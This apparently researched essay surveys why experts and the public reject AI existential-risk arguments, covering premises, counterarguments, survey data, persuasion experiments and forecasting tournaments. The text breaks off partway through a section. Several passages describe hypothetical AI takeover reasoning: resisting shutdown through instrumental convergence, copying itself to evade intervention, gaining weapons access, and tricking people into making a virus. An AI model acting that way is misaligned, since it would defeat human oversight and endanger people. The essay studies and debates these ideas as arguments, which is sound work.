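# Why people reject arguments about AI risk: lack of exposure, bias or reasonable distrust

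## What exactly do people reject when they reject an AI-risk argument?

An AI-risk argument is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has a non-negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, or that this chance should guide what people do now. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence might soon far surpass human intelligence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the dangers in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who has since won a Nobel Prize, left Google so that he could speak freely about them.

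Many informed people remain unconvinced by AI-risk arguments. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) collects the objections that critics make in newspapers, blogs and interviews. One of these critics, Santa Fe Institute professor Melanie Mitchell, told *El País* in 2024 that the claim that AI could destroy humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". She added that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, and that talk of extinction distracted from more important things. She thinks the probability is low, doubts a step in the reasoning and denies that the danger deserves priority, and someone could hold any one of these views without the other two.

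Here, "skeptics" are people who think an AI-caused existential catastrophe is very unlikely, and "the concerned" are people who think it is likely enough to require action.

### The basic argument

Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, give the best-known line of reasoning in four steps. Dividing their steps a little more finely gives five premises:

1. People will build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion.
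2. Those systems will pursue goals. They will make plans and carry them out, and not merely answer questions.
3. Some of those goals will conflict with what humans want.
4. Systems with such goals will gain the upper hand over humans and keep it.
5. The future that results will be an existential catastrophe.

The case for premise 2 is largely commercial, because a system that can pursue an objective on its own saves its owner work. For premise 3, Swoboda and colleagues retell the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. It is hard to specify exactly what we want, and a system that pursues the specification will act on the mistakes in it too.

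Premise 4 depends on what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Whatever a system's final goal, it will achieve that goal better if it keeps running, acquires resources and stops anyone from changing the goal. So a system with almost any ambitious goal has a reason to resist being switched off. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread.

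Many versions add an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI systems faster and faster. Carlsmith puts little weight on it, and a gradual loss of control would also satisfy premise 4. A person who finds the explosion far-fetched has therefore rejected one version of the argument but may not have rejected the others.

Premise 5 is ambiguous because researchers define "existential risk" differently. Swoboda and colleagues use the term only for extinction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, also include near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world where AI systems hold political control and leave people free in their private lives. Carlsmith defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Someone who expects machines to run the world's governments and keep everybody comfortable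 could therefore count as a skeptic or as one of the concerned, depending on the definition.

People who worry about AI risk also differ widely in how much they claim. Carlsmith assigned a probability to each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070. In May 2022 he raised the figure to more than 10%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treat doom as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Someone could think Yudkowsky and Soares are badly wrong and Carlsmith is about right.

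### Denying a premise

The fullest list of objections to individual premises is in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk) by Grace (2022), who takes the risk seriously. One of the larger holes Grace found in the argument concerns the word "goal".

The word has to mean something strong in premise 4. A system that always does whatever scores highest on some fixed measure of value will have a use for every resource in the universe, and so will come into conflict with everyone else. Premise 2 supports only a weaker meaning. Customers want a system that reliably gets a house tidy or a product sold, and a machine can do that without looking for strange new ways to reach its objective or trying to make itself more single-minded. Grace calls such machines "weak pseudo-agents". She adds that if single-minded machines are as hard to use safely as people worried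 about AI risk believe, buyers have a reason to prefer the weaker sort. Her argument dates from August 2022 and is partly a prediction about what companies would build, so later events are relevant to it.

Grace argues against premise 4 by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from what a whole society has accumulated and hardly at all from his own intellect. So a machine somewhat cleverer than any human would not automatically be more powerful than humanity. Grace does not push this argument as far as she could, because she guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing that shared knowledge and at coordinating.

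Grace also restates the whole argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals and can do things no individual can, and nobody knows how to make their goals match human welfare exactly. Yet few people expect corporations to end humanity. One can answer that corporations are made up of humans, or are not clever or coherent enough, but Grace points out that the original argument must then include that difference as a premise.

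Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that Grace's objections either have answers in existing work or disappear if the argument is changed slightly. That may be true, and a skeptic should address the best version of the argument. But it also means that someone can correctly refute the version she heard without having addressed a better one. Grace herself concluded that existential risk from AI was "a reasonable concern", but she did not see how to reach the view that it was overwhelmingly likely.

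### Putting the probability low

Other critics accept that the premises could be true but still expect things to turn out well. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct one such view as the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. On this view, before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, allow it access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off, and they could stop at any of these points. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that humans would notice the danger and turn the computers off, but by 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk himself, mainly because of malicious use.

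Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are worthless, because a superintelligence would foresee the attempt to shut it down, copy itself elsewhere and gain access to the weapons on its own. This follows fairly directly from their definition of superintelligence as something far better than humans in nearly every domain, but it will not persuade a reader who, like Grace, doubts that intelligence converts into power so easily. Their case against the earliest checkpoint is more concrete. People would have to recognize a dangerous system before finishing it and then agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined, and Swoboda and colleagues infer that the laboratories would not stop when more was at stake. A skeptic can answer that the laboratories saw no emergency in 2023, so their conduct then is poor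 evidence of what they would do in one.

Small differences of this sort produce enormous ones in the final number. Cappelen and colleagues list four barriers between humanity and destruction:

- the science proves too hard;
- humanity bans the research;
- powerful systems turn out to have goals compatible with human survival;
- people manage to detect and disable the systems that do not.

Catastrophe requires all four barriers to fail. Someone who gives each barrier a 90% chance of holding if the earlier ones have failed puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand. With 50% for each barrier the chance is 6.25%, and with 10% it is about 66%. A ninefold difference in each barrier's chance of failing, between 10% and 90%, therefore produces a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of catastrophe.

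Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5% and that the strong optimist is overconfident. Their multiplication does not establish this; the work is done by their reasons for doubting each barrier. They also have the next few thousand years in mind, so their 5% and Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 are answers to different questions. (How far to trust any number from a long chain of uncertain premises is a separate problem.)

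### Accepting the probability, denying that it should govern action

The step from a probability to a decision usually goes through expected value. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 expected deaths

Nobody in this example predicts 80 million deaths. Either everyone dies or no one does, and the figure is an average over the two, weighted by how likely they are. Now suppose that a research program cuts the chance by one in a million, from 1% to 0.9999%:

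0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 lives saved in expectation

If the program cost $40 million, that would be $5,000 a life. (Removing a millionth *of the 1%*, by contrast, would save only 80 lives.) Reasoning like this makes a very small change in probability look like an excellent use of money. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether tiny probabilities of vast stakes should carry such weight.

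A person can accept the 1% and still refuse to act on it, because some objections have no bearing on how large the risk is. One is what Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument. Critics who make it hold that talk of extinction feeds investment and hype, lets technology executives dominate policy, and draws companies' and lawmakers' attention to the future, all at the expense of people whom AI harms now. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, makes a version of this argument.

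Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They suggest that ChatGPT explains both the investment in AI and the worry about it. In 2024, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. This example covers only one state in one year, and it cannot show how much attention present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the paper's seven co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute.

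Swoboda and colleagues also examine an Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI becomes dangerous only through human carelessness, greed or folly, and since there is already good reason to work on those failings, takeover scenarios need few resources of their own. They reply that people may have to study the scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

The starkest example comes from the concerned side's own literature. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, allows that the chance of catastrophe may be high and argues that building superintelligence can be worth it anyway, for people now alive. Without it they have about 40 years left on average. If it went well, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills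 everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. Other versions of his model favor waiting while safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom leaves future generations out of the sum on purpose, and a note at the head of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that other important factors would count in a verdict on the best timeline. Still, this is the same kind of arithmetic as the 8,000 lives, and it points the other way because different things went into it.

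### When there is no objection

Some people read the five premises, find no flaw in them, and still think the conclusion must be wrong. They are relying on an intuition. An intuition is a judgment, not derived from a stated argument, that something is true or that a choice is right. People who worry about AI risk have intuitions too, for instance that it is reckless to create something smarter than oneself.

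The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) sets out philosophers' competing accounts of what intuitions are. David Lewis held that they are simply opinions. Others count any belief that a person forms without consciously inferring it from another belief, and a third group thinks an intuition is a distinct experience in which something *seems* true. An intuition can persist after the person stops believing it, which supports the last view. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line still looks longer than the other even to someone who has measured both and found them equal. Similarly, a person might come to accept an AI-risk argument and still find it absurd every time she thinks of it.

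The Encyclopedia treats the hunches of experienced nurses and firefighters as a different case because they come from long practice. An AI researcher's feeling that the argument has gone wrong somewhere may also come partly from practice, though nobody has practice at predicting human extinction.

### Three explanations of rejection

One explanation for why people reject these arguments is lack of exposure, meaning they haven't met the arguments in a form that their defenders would accept. Reading that Hinton left Google because he was worried does not count as exposure. Another is bias, meaning people hold their belief because of something other than the evidence, such as a salary, group loyalty or discomfort. A third is reasonable distrust, the view that people have good grounds to doubt reasoning with an extreme conclusion even when they cannot find the faulty step. Grace mentions the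 "population bomb" as a compelling abstract argument whose prediction failed because the argument did not fit reality well enough. Carlsmith has some sympathy with distrust of long-range forecasts, but he thinks people can do better than "brute agnosticism", because whatever they do about the future amounts to a bet on it.

These explanations lead one to expect different behavior.

| If the skeptic's reason is | On hearing the arguments | In long debate | After new events |
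|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of exposure | A clear move toward concern | Most of the gap closes once both sides know the same arguments | A reaction much like that of the concerned, once the arguments are familiar |
| Bias | Little movement; a new objection replaces each one that fails | The gap stays or widens | The event counts as confirmation, whatever it was |
| Reasonable distrust | Little movement, perhaps with an admission that no flaw is visible | Agreement on what is in dispute, but not on the distant future | Movement in either direction, according to how directly the event tests a premise |

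These tests are rough, because an argument can persuade people without being good, as advertising does. Bias and reasonable distrust look much alike when people have only arguments to go on, so events should be the best way to tell them apart. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord says that people now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI could be dangerous, but later will only need to look at what existing systems can do. If he is right, distrust of theory should matter less over time, and skeptics who don't change their minds once the systems themselves are dangerous will find it harder to explain their position as caution.

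The same table applies to people worried about AI risk, with the directions reversed. Some of them have never read a list like Grace's, and some have careers or friendships that depend on the danger being real. If capable, goal-pursuing systems become common and none seeks power for years, worried people should lower their estimates of the risk, and skeptics should raise theirs if such systems do seek power.

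Different explanations can apply to different people, and all three can apply to the same person. One skeptic may never have met the argument, while another knows it thoroughly and distrusts it for good reasons. A software engineer might have seen only headlines about extinction, own shares that would fall if governments restricted AI, and remember several confident predictions of disaster that did not come true. Giving her a better version of the argument would address her lack of exposure, but not her financial interest or her memory of the failed predictions. Proof that her shares had influenced her would not show that she was wrong about those predictions.

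## Have the skeptics heard the arguments, and does hearing them change minds?

If skeptics reject AI risk only because they haven't heard the arguments, then people who know the arguments should worry more than people who don't, and people who hear them for the first time should become much more concerned. Researchers have tested the first prediction with surveys, and the second with short readings and a public event.

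### How many AI researchers are skeptics?

Katja Grace, whose counterarguments to the basic argument appear above, also leads the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. The newest answers date from December 2024 and were published in September 2026. One question asked researchers how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

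The commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the same survey as 1%, 10% and 25%. If only respondents who answered 1% or less count as skeptics, at least a quarter are skeptics, but if everyone below 10% counts, nearly half are. A researcher who answers 5% may well consider herself unconvinced, yet Carlsmith's first estimate was also about 5%, and he takes the danger seriously.

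Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in one of six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 responses, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. If half of those who didn't reply would have answered 1% or less, skeptics make up about 48% of the whole group (0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 50%). If only a tenth would have, the figure is about 12%. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues looked for signs of participation bias among the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 round. A check like this can compare how readily different groups reply, but it can't show what the people who didn't reply think.

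Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. It is hard to say in which direction this biases the result. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, covers filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One put the chance of human extinction at about half, and another at 10% or more. But Palisade Research, the nonprofit that made the films, found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they include too many people from safety teams.

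The wording of a question also affects the answers a great deal. AI Impacts asked for the year by which there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2042. When it asked the same about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two questions are close to equivalent, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't fully understand why the answers are 56 years apart. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the framing of the extinction question in the 2023 round, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's method against what Grace regards as misunderstandings. Whoever is right, a researcher who answers "5%" may be giving a rough impression that another wording would have changed.

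The median answer to the extinction question was 5% in 2023, so either researchers became more worried within about a year or a somewhat different set of them replied. Both rounds came before the AI incidents of summer 2026. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether a self-improving AI system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian technology site Playtech, 7.8% found this not at all plausible. Few rejected the idea outright, but "major risk" covers far more than existential catastrophe, and a person can find something plausible and still think it very unlikely.

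### Do the skeptics know less?

None of these surveys shows whether the people with low estimates have heard the arguments. Field (2025) asked about this directly in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field, a fellow of the ERA:AI program in Cambridge, emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people with a background in machine learning and received 111 responses (about 10%). Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom had come through the same fellowship.

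Respondents rated how well they knew four AI safety terms and four machine learning terms, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The safety terms included "instrumental convergence", the idea that premise 4 of the basic argument depends on; "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors; and "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

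| Term | Respondents who had at most heard of it |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 43% |

Many people in AI safety regard "instrumental convergence" as a basic term, but only 21% of these experts knew it a fair amount or well. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had *heard* of it.

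Knowing a term is a poor measure of exposure to the idea, though. For example, 51% of respondents agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems. That is close to the meaning of "instrumental convergence", but fewer than half as many people knew the term well. Many of those who agreed must have met the idea under another name or worked it out for themselves. The last two rows of the table are a useful comparison. About two in five respondents had at most heard of Markov random fields, a way of representing how random variables depend on one another, but that doesn't mean they had never met the main ideas of machine learning.

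Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements. 43% agreed that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Field treats the 77% as evidence that few experts disagree with the premises of AI safety. That inference is too strong, because someone could agree while thinking only of AI-assisted cyberattacks or autonomous weapons.

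The most important result here is that respondents who were more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" tended to agree less that the risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where zero would mean no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring it gives about 0.05, so familiarity with the term statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

Some of the gaps look larger as percentages. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Among those who knew "instrumental convergence" that well, 29% expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 23 of the 111 respondents (21%) knew "instrumental convergence" that well, so the 29% is six or seven people.

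Field concludes that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises, but the data fit several other explanations about as well.

To begin with, worry could cause the reading. People who suspect that AI is dangerous look for books and papers about the danger and pick up the vocabulary on the way, while people who think the idea is silly find something else to read. This would produce the same correlation even if the arguments had never changed a single mind. (It is one instance of a wider problem about who becomes an expert in this field.)

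The safety researchers in the sample are another difficulty. They are few, and their average scores on all nine statements are what seven people would produce, so there may have been only seven of them, or about 8% of those who rated the statements. But they differ so much from everyone else that they can produce a correlation almost by themselves. Suppose that among the other respondents there is no link at all between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated, and likewise none within the safety group. The correlation in the full sample is then

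*r* = *p*(1 − *p*) × *a* × *b*

where *p* is the safety researchers' share of the sample, and *a* and *b* are the gaps between their averages and everyone else's in familiarity and in belief, both in standard deviations. The average scores that Field reports put *b* at about −1.4. If the safety researchers were two standard deviations more familiar with the term, which is a guess but not a wild one, then

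*r* = 0.08 × 0.92 × 2 × (−1.4) ≈ −0.21

That is nearly all of the −0.23, so a few fellows from an AI safety program might account for the finding, and familiarity might make no difference to anyone else. Recalculating without them would test this.

The response rate is a related problem, because academics who have never heard of AI safety and have no interest in it are probably the least likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. The lack-of-exposure explanation is about these same academics.

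Finally, similar reasoning could be used against Field's conclusion. The most concerned respondents were slightly *less* familiar with the machine-learning terms, so a skeptic could argue that worry about AI stems from unfamiliarity with how AI systems work. Anyone who finds that inference hasty should be equally cautious about Field's.

### People who heard the arguments and still objected

A more direct approach is to explain the arguments to researchers and listen to their responses. In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts about AI risk. Field transcribed 42 of these interviews, in which each expert heard standard arguments for existential risk and responded to them. Field then used a language model to extract the main objections. The nine statements in Field's survey came out of this process, including the claims that AI better than the best human scientists is too far away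 to worry about, that future systems will be tools without goals, and that people can always switch a system off.

So the researchers raised these objections just after hearing the arguments from someone who knew the material well. The interviews can't show how far anyone's view moved, and they date from before ChatGPT, when it was easier to think that such systems were far off. But they make it hard to believe that hearing the arguments once removes most researchers' objections.

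Gates also noticed that machine-learning researchers prefer material that is technical rather than philosophical and written by other machine-learning researchers. A weaker version of the lack-of-exposure explanation could therefore still be true. A researcher may have heard the argument in a form that its defenders consider good but that people with her training do not take seriously.

Some of the written comments from Field's respondents, who had each read a short passage on AI, point more toward distrust than ignorance. One respondent said that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph. By the same logic, the respondent argued, Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) would eventually require transistors smaller than the Planck length, at which known physics stops working. Another wrote that there was "no evidence, just the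 usual dramatic narrativization of events". These readers understood at least part of the passage and object to that kind of reasoning, so more of it is unlikely to persuade them.

Other skeptics are well informed. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI. She objects that evidence must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI system could cause extinction by designing and releasing a deadly virus. He compares it to building with Lego without the instructions. The ingredients, temperature and order of steps all have to be right, he says, and if that were easy, designing drugs would be easy too.

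Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who is concerned about AI risk, replies in the same article that a much smarter system could trick a human into making the virus. Xing's objection also doesn't address the whole argument, since a catastrophe need not involve a virus. Still, neither critic's view can be explained by not having heard that AI might kill everyone. It is unclear how many skeptics resemble them, because journalists tend to quote people who have thought about the subject.

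### What a short argument does

Field also put a small randomized experiment into the survey. Software gave each respondent one of four short readings:

- an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and textbook author, on fears about alignment;
- part of Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about other technologies;
- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*;
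- a *WIRED* news article about AI that mentions neither human-level AI nor extinction, as a baseline.

The respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Agreement that the risks are overstated fell a little, but not by enough to rule out chance. The four readings had similar effects, though respondents liked Russell's excerpt best. Field suggests that experts hold settled worldviews and may become defensive when challenged.

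That may be so, but the experiment was too small to establish it. Only 87 people, about 22 per passage, reached the questions after the reading, so only a large effect would have been detectable. The passages also took less than five minutes to read. The result counts against the idea that one good excerpt converts experts, but an excerpt might still shift their views slightly.

A larger poll shows what such a nudge might look like in the general public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of polling that Grace ran with Nathan Young, her co-author on the ten arguments for AI risk. About 570 Americans took part, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5,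 then estimated the chance again. Grace calls the poll "small and scrappy" and warns that nobody checked the analysis carefully.

In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, from a starting average of 24% across the poll. If people who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split as uneven as 20 to 15 would still occur about one time in fourteen. So it is not certain that the arguments had any effect.

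One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. Grace and Young introduced it with the same words as the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, but its overall results were much like those of the genuine arguments. The compellingness ratings are therefore hard to read as a sign that people had followed the reasoning. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

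The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, which is a problem for campaigners, who constantly cite worried experts. One reader of the post suggested that, because the argument mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, someone who started at 20% might reasonably lower their estimate toward that. The arguments that did best were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, while those about AI as a second intelligent species did less well. With only about 45 people per argument, the ranking could easily change if the test were repeated.

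In the first round, the poll listed counterarguments underneath each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. If people who changed their estimate were equally likely to move in either direction, a split this uneven would occur about one time in eighty. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. The direction of the effect seems to have depended on whether participants saw one side or both, though the first-round sample was small and the rounds were not a randomized comparison.

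People gave substantially lower probabilities when they chose from buttons, which included "less than 1%", than when they typed a number or moved a slider. Because the answer format affected responses this much, a shift of 1.3 points is hard to interpret.

### An hour at Harvard

Longer exposure to the arguments has changed people's views more. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand. One was that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have, because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked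 questions for another 13 minutes.

About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They chose among seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range afterward, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

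The size of the change depended on how much people had already heard or read about the arguments.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all.) The newcomers also became much more confident in their answers. The lack-of-exposure explanation predicts roughly this pattern, in which the arguments change the views of people who haven't heard them but have little effect on people who have. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, so it means very little.

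There are good reasons to discount the result. Soares co-wrote the paper that evaluates his talk. There was no control group, such as an audience that answered the same questions before and after an unrelated lecture. People who have spent an hour listening to a speaker may give the answer they think he wants, even anonymously, and newcomers with no settled view may be the most likely to do so. Nobody asked the audience again a month later. The ranges were also coarse. A single step in the middle of the scale counts as 20 points, so an average rise of six points could mean that a third of the audience moved up one step and hardly anyone else moved.

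The audience was also far from typical. Before the event, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares compare this with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who find the idea ridiculous do not usually attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Few skeptics were present, so the event shows how people who are already worried respond to hearing the case in more detail.

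One finding fits the lack-of-exposure explanation badly. Participants who arrived knowing a great deal about the arguments were not noticeably more worried than those who knew only a little. If the arguments raise concern and the effect lasts, the well-read participants should have started out more worried. A gap appeared only after the participants heard the arguments, when the newcomers became more worried than the well-read participants. Perhaps hearing the arguments for the first time raises concern, and later reading reduces it.

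But the choice to attend could also have hidden a real difference. Newcomers with no particular worry would have stayed home, so those who came were probably more worried than most people who know as little as they did. The survey also asked about prior familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed people's sense of how much they had known. So the lack of a correlation at Harvard does not refute the one Field found, though it is a reason to rely on Field's result less.

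### How much could exposure explain?

In the newest AI Impacts survey, a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and about a quarter answered 25% or more. Percentage points are a misleading measure of the gap between these groups, because going from 1% to 13% takes far stronger reasons than going from 50% to 62%. A better measure is odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and 25% means odds of 1 to 3, so moving from 1% to 25% means multiplying the odds by 33.

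The newcomers at Harvard moved by 12 points from somewhere near 50%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6. If an hour like that had the same effect on a researcher at 1%, she would end up at about 1.6%. Since effects on odds multiply, the share of the distance she has covered is a ratio of logarithms:

ln 1.6 / ln 33 ≈ 0.13

Taken at face value, without allowing for self-selection or politeness to the speaker, the most favorable result available would close about an eighth of the gap. Field's correlation, also taken at face value, accounts for about a twentieth of the variation in one related belief. Both numbers are rough, and an average may hide a few people whose views changed a lot. But there is no sign in any of these studies that one good explanation would make most skeptical researchers concerned.

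An hour is also a short time in which to change someone's mind. A person who needs months to think about a new idea, or needs to put her objections to someone who can answer them, could seem impossible to persuade in all of these studies. A better test is an adversarial collaboration that kept skeptical and concerned forecasters in discussion for eight weeks.

Lack of exposure probably matters more among the general public than among researchers, because more of the public have never heard the arguments. This may be changing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), the debate reached many people outside the field after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. But much of what they heard was that some experts are afraid, which was the least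 persuasive argument in the AI Impacts poll.

Fuller exposure to the arguments can also make people less concerned. Someone who knows the literature knows Grace's objections as well as the five premises, and when participants in the AI Impacts poll saw both sides, most of those whose views changed became less worried. Many worried people may have seen only one side themselves. If everyone read all the arguments, some skeptics would probably raise their estimates and some worried people would probably lower theirs, and it is hard to guess from these studies which group would be larger.

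## Does long and careful debate bring the two sides together?

Most people in the studies above spent an hour or less on the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, gave skeptical and concerned people four months in 2022 and eight weeks in 2023.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. Participants deliberated in four stages, according to an account Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The organizers rewarded participants for sharing good arguments as well as for forecasting well.

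*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a broader category of AI catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The two groups often agreed about the near future. Experts expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. Both groups underestimated AI progress.

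Some readers thought the tournament was not a fair test. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion among a dozen other topics was too little even for a smart person. Peter McCluskey, who took part, admitted he was unprepared to argue with smart people who thought recent AI progress was hype, because he had mostly forgotten that they held this view. Another participant recalled that team discussion declined over the months.

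### Eight weeks in 2023

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a second project, which they designed partly to answer these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree have to describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed article on the project in December 2025.

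The organizers recruited 11 skeptics who had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organizers found them through the effective altruism community and recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation funding the project. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and worry about AI is common among its members.

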